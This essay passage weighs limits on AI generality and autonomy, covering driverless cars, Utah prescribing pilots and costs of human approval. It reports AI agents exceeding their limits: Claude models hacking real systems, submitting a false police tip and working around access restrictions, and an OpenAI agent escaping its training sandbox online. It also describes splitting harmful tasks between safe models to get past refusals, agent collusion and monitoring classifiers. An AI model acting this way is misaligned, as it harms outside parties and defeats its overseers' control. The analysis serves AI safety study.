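Drexler made this argument about systems that only answer questions, and it is weaker for agents. Limiting generality is attractive because a narrow system can keep its goals, its memory and a continuing job, but such a system makes repeated decisions that other agents can often see. Companies also tend to build many agents from one model. Tomašev and colleagues say this helps coordination because copies are less likely to conflict, but Drexler lists it among the things that make collusion easier.

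Copies can also fail together without colluding. Ten critics built from one model may all miss the same errors and so be hardly better than one critic. A single shared flaw could undermine the Predictor's guardrail in a similar way.

Drexler's opponents argue that systems far more intelligent than people would find unforeseen ways to cooperate if they all gained from it. He replies that nobody has given an explicit argument for why this must happen. A more practical difficulty is that a system meant to catch collusion has to understand deception and the behaviour of other AI systems, which is some of the knowledge that narrow systems are supposed to lack.

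Experiments on pricing show that agents can collude without being general. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that agents built on language models also arrived at high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices were.

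The agents in both experiments had the same skill and an obvious common interest in high prices. It would be much harder for agents with different skills to collude in escaping control, and these results are only weak evidence that they could.

### Combining models that are each safe

A person can also combine models on purpose, and the models need not cooperate or even have goals. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that accepts them but lacks the skill to carry them out. To produce code with a security hole, the strong model fulfills a harmless request for sound code, and the weak model then inserts the hole. In another version, the weak model writes harmless questions related to a harmful task, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses the answers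 to do the task. The pairs produced insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative messages far more often than either model did alone.

Attackers have since split up tasks in the same way outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers broke the work into small tasks that looked innocent when given to Claude separately.

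Both cases involved general models, which were safe because they refused or because they were weak. Limiting a model to a narrow field should be a stronger safeguard, because an attacker has to find a separate model for each missing field. But once those models exist, this safeguard fails in the same way, because a second model could put the missing facts in the prompt, as the researchers did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

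### Systems that are expert only in building AI

Suppose a regulator lets AI systems act on their own in any single field, and a company chooses machine learning. Its system can't translate, drive or diagnose, so measured by the range of tasks it performs well, it is about as narrow as a chess engine. But it can train a translator if someone asks for one. The system is therefore broad in what it can build for anyone willing to wait and pay for the computing power.

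CAIS depends on this ability. In Drexler's account, a request goes first to existing services. If none of them fits, it goes to systems that can learn a new task from fresh data, and then to systems that search for better network designs, training methods and datasets. He treats developing an AI system with a given amount of computing power and time as a bounded task. That may be true, but the task could still produce an unbounded agent. Drexler accepts that advanced services could build one, though he thinks people would have little reason to want it when services can do the same jobs. That seems too optimistic, since a company or government might want a general agent just to get ahead of its rivals.

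A rule that allows narrow autonomy therefore needs an exception for AI research, and "AI research" is a poor boundary for it. The work consists largely of programming, statistics, preparing data and running experiments, which are useful in many other fields, and a developer could divide them between several narrow systems. It would be more practical to forbid particular acts. Without human approval, no AI system or group of systems could:

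- start or direct the training of a model that would exceed the limit on generality
- retrain or distil an existing general model, which can take so little computing power that a threshold based on computing power would miss it
- connect specialists under a new orchestrator, or give an existing one more specialists to call on
- change the tests and access controls that enforce these rules.

A system could still improve a translator or suggest an experiment. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. This is plausible for a large training run, which is expensive and has a definite start, but less so for a new orchestrator, which might be a few hundred lines of code. Whoever gives approval also has to judge, before a system exists, how general it will be.

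These prohibitions also would not stop a narrow system from designing a general agent that a person could then start training. To prevent this, the rule would also have to forbid people from building general agents, no matter who or what designed them.

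## Allowing autonomy only inside a fixed domain

American regulators already let a few AI systems act on their own within narrow, stated limits. Driverless taxis carry passengers through several cities, and in Utah an AI system can issue prescriptions for acne. AI companies similarly test general models on closed networks, but in 2026 several of those models acted on real websites and computer systems that they should have left alone.

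### Where a driverless car may drive

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as road type, area, speed and weather. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of one city at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, except in thick fog or snow.

The size of the domain is separate from the degree of autonomy. On the engineers' scale for self-driving cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents, a Level 4 car needs no human backup but drives itself only inside its domain, whereas a Level 5 car would have no such restriction. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and they stay there when the company expands their domain to a new city or to motorways.

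A car usually stays in its domain because its software never plans a route outside the mapped area. Weather and breakdowns are harder to handle, since they can put a moving car outside its domain without warning. A Level 4 car then has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over and stopping. Waymo's remote staff can respond when a car's software requests information, but the software normally keeps control of the driving.

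Stopping or pulling over can itself do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and then tried to pull over, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Scientist AI's guardrail has the same weakness, since blocking an action can also do harm.

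The approval process for a larger domain depends on the state. In California, a company describes the domain in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles and certifies that its cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. The company needs the department's approval before it adds new areas, types of road or higher speeds, and a separate commission decides whether it may charge passengers. Texas required no state permit until a 2025 law introduced one. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does not approve domains in advance, but it collects crash reports, investigates defects and can force a recall.

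### Crashes and recalls

The safety record inside these domains is good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) measures Waymo's driverless trips in four cities against human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, though the researchers work for Waymo.

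Insurance claims show a similar result. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had.

Neither study can show much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the expected number of deaths in 56.7 million miles of average human driving is only about 0.7. A fleet could be half or twice as deadly as human drivers and still record one death or none over that distance.

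The recalls show what goes wrong inside an approved domain. Waymo's filings with the federal regulator for 2024 and 2025 describe four software faults.

| Date of recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a vehicle on tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Could drive past a stopped school bus |

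Stopped school buses are common on the roads where Waymo had permission to drive. Yet the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars passed them illegally even after the company updated its software to prevent this. An operational design domain specifies where a car may drive, so other tests have to establish whether it drives well there. Because the cars run the same software, a single fault can affect thousands of them at once, although one update can usually fix them all.

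### Whether the car is narrow in competence

A Waymo car is limited in both its permissions and its capabilities. It is permitted to drive only within its operational design domain, though it could physically drive beyond it. Its driving software has learned to perceive traffic and plan a path through it, but cannot write a computer program and has no skill at persuading anyone. If every restriction on its route failed, the car might kill somebody on an unfamiliar road, which is why the domain matters, but it could not copy itself to another computer or talk an engineer out of switching it off.

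This may become less true as carmakers borrow from general models. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Waymo component trained using Gemini, Google's general model, whose knowledge of the world helps with rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo then distils its large driving models into smaller ones that run in the car. If distillation transfers only driving skill, the car's abilities stay narrow. How much else transfers has to be tested, and crash rates don't measure it. The system could become much more general while the regulator's approved streets stayed the same.

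### Prescribing from a short list

Utah has given an AI system narrow permission to prescribe medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a system from Nolla Health that can issue a new acne prescription without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of creams and gels applied to the skin. That rules out isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects.

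Physicians check the system less closely as it gains a record:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that oversight should vary with an agent's autonomy, because a single standard would burden some agents needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. Utah's stages apply that idea to one system over time.

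The first two stages should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the system makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, in the first 100 prescriptions and about 39% in the first 500. Reviewers would more likely than not reach the weekly samples without having seen it. The drug list, by contrast, limits how much harm a mistake can do even if nobody notices it. A wrong choice of cream might cause a rash or leave the acne untreated, but a system that could choose any drug in a pharmacy could make a fatal mistake.

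An earlier Utah pilot, run with the company Doctronic, has a much longer list. Its system can renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but only for patients who already have a prescription. The list excludes controlled substances such as strong opioids, and physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Although the list is longer, the system is allowed to make a narrower range of decisions, because a doctor has already decided that the patient should take the medicine.

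Both pilots limit what a system may do by specifying which drugs it may prescribe and how physicians check it. A general language model could meet these limits just as well as a model that knew only about skin. Doctronic's system is built from language models, so it has some ability in many fields unrelated to renewing prescriptions.

This breadth can help patients. Someone who asks about acne may also mention suicidal thoughts or a mole that has changed shape, and a system with wider knowledge is more likely to recognise that they need a doctor. It also makes the drug list a weaker limit than it looks. If ordinary software checks every order against the list, a patient who talks the model into prescribing oxycodone still cannot get it from the pharmacy. But the list does not control what the model tells the patient, so the model could give bad advice about a drug it cannot prescribe, or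 persuade somebody to stop taking one.

### General models on real websites

Companies usually confine general models with software. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., July 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is "least privilege", which in computer security means giving a program only the access its task requires. The report also recommends sandboxes, controlled environments that contain an agent's mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both used sandboxes and similar restrictions in 2026, and both disclosed failures.

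On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction on access to data, and evading limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than some incidents it had disclosed earlier.

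One case involved an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police site and filled in the form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). It left the contact fields blank.

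Nothing suggests that the model had a hidden aim. Completing a form was a natural example of a task on that page, and the set-up let the model submit the result to a live site. A specialist model unable to write plausible English could not have made the same mistake. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

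The more serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. As a result, they attacked real systems while apparently working on an exercise.

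A false belief explains part of this, but probably not all of it. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, then had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

By August, Anthropic had also added a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

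### OpenAI's pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent was practising web searches during training. It was supposed to see only an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the gap to a configuration error.

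OpenAI had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to its statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was false, and the second is doubtful because an agent stayed online for two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

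Around the same time, OpenAI was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which agents collected information that was already public and then posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. The unwanted step was the posting, so a limit on what the agents could read would not have helped.

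OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company now bars internet access in all frontier training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says its aspiration is for this documentation to become a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation.

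OpenAI published further details on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but the longer figure presumably includes the time it took to notice the problem. The 35 seconds start only when a person or a program gives the instruction, so the faster shutdown does not help if monitoring misses a breach.

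### What a system can do once it is outside

All of these limits sometimes fail, and the harm that can follow depends on what the AI system can still do without them.

| System | What keeps it in its domain | Who can widen the domain | What it could do if the limit failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Maps, routing software and a safe stop | The company, with state approval in California | Drive badly on unfamiliar roads |
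| Utah prescribing system | A drug list and physicians' checks | The company, with the state's agreement | Order unsuitable drugs, and use any other skills its model has |
| General model in a sandbox | Network settings and monitoring | The company's staff, sometimes by mistake | Use all its skills on real systems |

A self-driving car cannot write software, so its makers can misjudge the boundary of its domain without also having to worry that the car will write a program to widen it. A general model kept in one domain still has the abilities that would matter outside it, and some of these, such as finding flaws in software, also help it get out. As general models improve, the same software restrictions have to withstand more skilful attempts to get around them, whereas a better driving model is no harder to keep within its mapped area.

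At the airline that connects a general model only to its booking system, a programmer might later add a tool for sending email, and another mistake might give the model access to the company's internal network. The model might behave exactly as before for months. But if it then follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a customer's message, it can write convincing emails to staff and look for weaknesses in the network. The same two mistakes would give an attacker very little if the airline instead used a booking program that had only learned to match passengers to seats.

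The change in the table's last column can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Waymo has to ask before it extends its domain in California, so officials can refuse. In the OpenAI case, a gap in the restrictions extended the agent's domain to part of the public internet, and no one could refuse the extension because no one knew about it.

### How often confinement fails

Most confined models never do this. After finding the fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments and many from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, and no others of similar or greater severity.

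That rate depends heavily on what counts as a chance to fail. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had neither a route to an outside system nor a reason to attack one. An earlier search covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a still more demanding test. Britain's AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

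| Cases counted | Number of cases | Incidents found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs with internet on and safeguards off | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The incidents in the rows differ in severity, and the 141,000 transcripts left out a group that contained the fourth case, but the differences between the rows are far too large for these problems to explain. The wider search better indicates how an airline's booking assistant behaves on a normal day. AISI's test is closer to what happens when a capable model has a demanding goal, a way out and no other safeguard. The argument for limiting AI systems is mainly about that situation. A long record of uneventful deployments is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests,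 because it mostly shows that models seldom have both the means and a reason to leave.

Rare failures can also add up when a system is used heavily. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could still mean nearly 100 attempts daily, though most would presumably be trivial.

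Several findings support confinement. In recent tests inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach resources it should not have reached. Models did exploit configuration mistakes, but they did not compromise any outside system. In the four hacking incidents, the models kept to the exercise they had been given, did not hide their actions and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Singapore Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

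If so, companies can make narrow permission much more reliable by setting it up properly, and that is probably enough for a booking assistant or a prescribing system. Narrow permission is less reassuring for the most capable models. The failures in 2026 happened at two of the companies with the most expertise in confining AI, and they came from mistakes in settings, which people will keep making. OpenAI paused training in September and expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

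## What each limit costs in performance and money

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was temporary, but a lasting limit on agency or generality would keep hurting its developer through slower work, weaker results or lost customers. The size of the loss would depend partly on whether rivals accept the same limit.

### Why agents may earn more and learn faster

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two arguments against limiting agency, one about economics and one about learning. The economic argument is that people pay for results, and a system that only gives advice leaves part of the work to a person, who is slow. For example, someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive and would rather not drive.

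Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much software can speed up a process that includes people. If people account for a share h of the time the process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a person causes half the delay in each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, and a rival without that person will win nearly every trade.

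People may also stop adding anything to the system's performance. In "advanced chess", a human player and a chess program compete as a team. In the late 1990s, the humans helped a good deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to the essay, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen argues that a system learns more from data it can choose. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that limit to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 attempts. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen's larger example is AlphaGo, which first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves of human Go players. It became superhuman by playing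 against itself, which took it into positions that no human game contained.

The essay also includes a short proof that agents can never perform worse than systems that only answer questions. An agent can always choose just to answer questions, so it should do at least as well. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

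The learning argument seems weaker against Scientist AI than against older proposals, because the essay defines agency broadly. Its definition includes choosing which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to study next. A system can do all of that without having preferences about what happens in the world. A developer could let the Predictor pick the most informative documents from a fixed collection without violating consequence-invariant training. The Predictor would still lack practice, which matters most for skills like operating a computer. The economic argument applies fully to Scientist AI.

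### What a person's approval costs

Suppose an AI agent needs 100 steps to finish a task and each step takes 10 seconds. Working alone, it finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 60 seconds approving each step, the task takes nearly two hours. If the person approves only the five steps that matter most, the task takes about 22 minutes.

| Time the AI needs per step | Alone | A person approves all 100 steps | A person approves five steps |
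|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 s | 7,000 s (7 times as long) | 1,300 s (1.3 times) |
| 1 second | 100 s | 6,100 s (61 times) | 400 s (4 times) |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 s | 6,010 s (601 times) | 310 s (31 times) |

The approvals add the same 6,000 or 300 seconds in every row, but the relative delay grows as the AI gets faster. For n steps of t seconds each and k approvals of h seconds each, the task takes 1 + kh/(nt) times as long as it would without approvals, and this ratio rises without limit as t shrinks. An arrangement that seems tolerable with today's model could be unworkable with one 100 times faster.

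The person's time also costs money. In an eight-hour day, an employee who approves every step can get through fewer than five such tasks, while one who approves five steps per task can get through 96. Running several agents at once reduces the waiting but not the hours of work.

The table leaves out the benefit of approvals, which can save time by preventing failed runs. If the agent alone succeeds half the time and has to start again after each failure, it needs two runs on average, or 2,000 seconds. Five approvals lengthen each run to 1,300 seconds, so they save time if they raise the success rate above 65%. If the agent alone succeeds 95% of the time, it averages about 1,050 seconds, and approvals can't save time even if they make it perfect. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep people involved when an agent is unreliable, but that reason disappears as agents improve.

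If the Predictor acts as a guardrail and takes as long to check each step as the agent takes to perform it, the task takes twice as long. The ratio stays at two if both systems speed up together. This looks like the cheapest way to use Scientist AI commercially, and Be Giant describes guarding other companies' agents, such as Claude and Gemini, as its first job. However, this differs from limiting agency because the system doing the work is still an agent.

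### How much work agents can do alone

The penalty matters only if agents can do valuable work without help. METR measures this ability by the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put that length at about five hours of software work for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

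The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, METR was describing the relevant abilities as rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

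METR's time horizon trend is real, but a doubling doesn't mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

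Ordinary work is a harder test than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times what OpenAI recorded and 41 times what Google recorded, and the gap was growing. Other forecasters made those extrapolations by converting general benchmark scores into task lengths, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But real projects have unclear goals and missing information, and agents plausibly cope with these much worse than with a well-defined test. If so, a company that keeps people in charge currently gives up less than the benchmark figures suggest.

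Consumers are adopting agents anyway. Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that the company's personal agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through a customer's own accounts. On December 2, the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Having an account doesn't prove regular use, and neither figure measures how much people let these agents do unsupervised. Still, millions of people signed up for a product that acts for them when good chatbots were already available, which roughly fits Branwen's economic argument.

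### What judgement is worth without action

Some of the value in a job lies in deciding what to do, and a system that leaves others to carry out its decisions might keep that value. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this in AI research. The model under test designed an experiment, read the results and designed the next one, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt at one of the eight open-ended research problems ended after 40 hours on an H100, a specialised AI processor, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, and the best human attempt on each served as the baseline.

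The score is the amount of experimental computing the expert used divided by the amount a researcher needs to reach the same result, so a researcher who needs half as much scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it would need about 17 processor hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 hours down to 9. The model's runs also cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

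On this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Sherburn found that the quality of their final results kept doubling at the slower rate. The time models take to reach a good answer seems to be improving much faster than the quality of their answers.

This result is encouraging for someone who wants to limit agency. A model that acted only through its written instructions beat strong human experts, so judgement alone can be worth a lot of money. But Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 as a general model that carries out tasks, not as a Scientist AI, and in the experiment it pursued a goal, a high score on the problem, over many rounds. The test limited the model's affordances but not its goal-directedness. The model also needed an agent to do the coding. The Predictor would need that and something else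 to propose the experiments, and nobody knows how good its ratings would be.

Judgement also gets harder when nobody has defined the problem in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. In the November METR update, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

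One likely reason for these weaknesses is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and gets much less feedback when the answer is a matter of opinion or takes years to confirm. Scientist AI could do better here, because its training doesn't depend on checkable tasks. But such judgement may be hard to learn from any data we have, in which case the Predictor would have the same trouble.

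### Paying for a new kind of model

A developer that limits agency by leaving the tools off an existing model spends almost nothing. Scientist AI is much more expensive because its designers want to train it from scratch on rewritten data. LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In February 2026 it was seeking money to grow to over 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

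The large increase came in September, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported, well over 300 times LawZero's funding. LawZero doesn't need that much money to run useful experiments. It could show on a small model that the rewriting step works, or that the Predictor's probabilities are well calibrated, and a larger laboratory could then adopt the method. But a guardrail has to match the capability of the agents it checks, so a guardrail for the best agents needs a model close to the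 best. The funding gap makes that very hard for LawZero to build alone. Its most realistic route to a competitive system is probably through a government or a company with far more computing power.

### The case for specialists

Some researchers favor limiting generality mainly for the sake of performance. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop aiming for general intelligence. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the networks behind modern image recognition. Like Leitão Filho and colleagues, they expect a specialist to beat a generalist with the same resources at the specialist's own task. They also point to "negative transfer", in which training a network on one task changes its weights in ways that harm its performance on another. Their main example of what specialization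 can achieve is the protein model AlphaFold.

They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats all others on average across every possible problem. The theorem is true but doesn't settle much, because almost all possible problems are meaningless noise that nobody would want to solve. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, such as grammar, arithmetic and the laws of physics, and a general model can learn that structure once and use it everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, and that a general model might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing each question to a different part of its network, as many leading models already do.

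Their proposal would also be a poor safety limit. They want a system that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and they measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. Such a system may start out narrow and soon master a second field.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) responds to arguments for generality. One is that a firm may do better by owning its whole supply chain, because contracts between separate specialists are costly to write and enforce. Another is that a service becomes more valuable when it connects with others from the same company. The authors reply that such integration concentrates power and risk. When foreign attackers got into Microsoft's cloud email in 2023, the breach potentially endangered all of Microsoft's customers, including those who used only a few of its services.

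The statistical argument for generality rests on Stein's paradox. Suppose researchers estimate ten unrelated quantities, each from one noisy measurement with an error variance of 1. If they treat the ten separately, the expected total squared error is 10. If they instead pull all the estimates towards a common point by the right amount, calculated from all ten measurements, the expected total is always below 10, and it falls to 2 if the true values all lie at that point. Pooling measurements in this way lowers the expected total error for any set of three or more quantities, even unrelated ones.

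El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that this ignores the cost of the extra computing, and that pooled data lets one malicious contributor corrupt everything. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so one of the ten estimates can get worse. A drug company that only needs protein structures has no reason to accept worse ones in exchange for better results on other tasks.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, however complicated it is inside. A company could therefore meet their standard for a specialised system by putting a huge general model behind a single service, such as translation. That is narrow permission, which reduces performance very little because the model keeps all its knowledge. Narrow competence means doing without that knowledge, and the evidence on how much this reduces performance is mixed.

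### Where general models caught up

In medicine, a general model had outscored a specialist by 2023. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine. With carefully designed prompts and no special medical training, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

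The same happened later in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They earned 28 of 42 points, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model earned 35 points on the new problems, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

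Protein design is a more recent and less complete case. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design proteins to attach to chosen targets by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs attached in laboratory tests across five targets, according to UA.News. Specialised biology models still helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. BindCraft, a specialised design program that Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, had success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the targets were different, but they don't suggest that specialised models are obsolete.

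| Field | Specialist | General model | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (2023) | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4: 90.2% | The general model |
| Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024): 28 points | Gemini (2025): 35 points | The general model, a year later |
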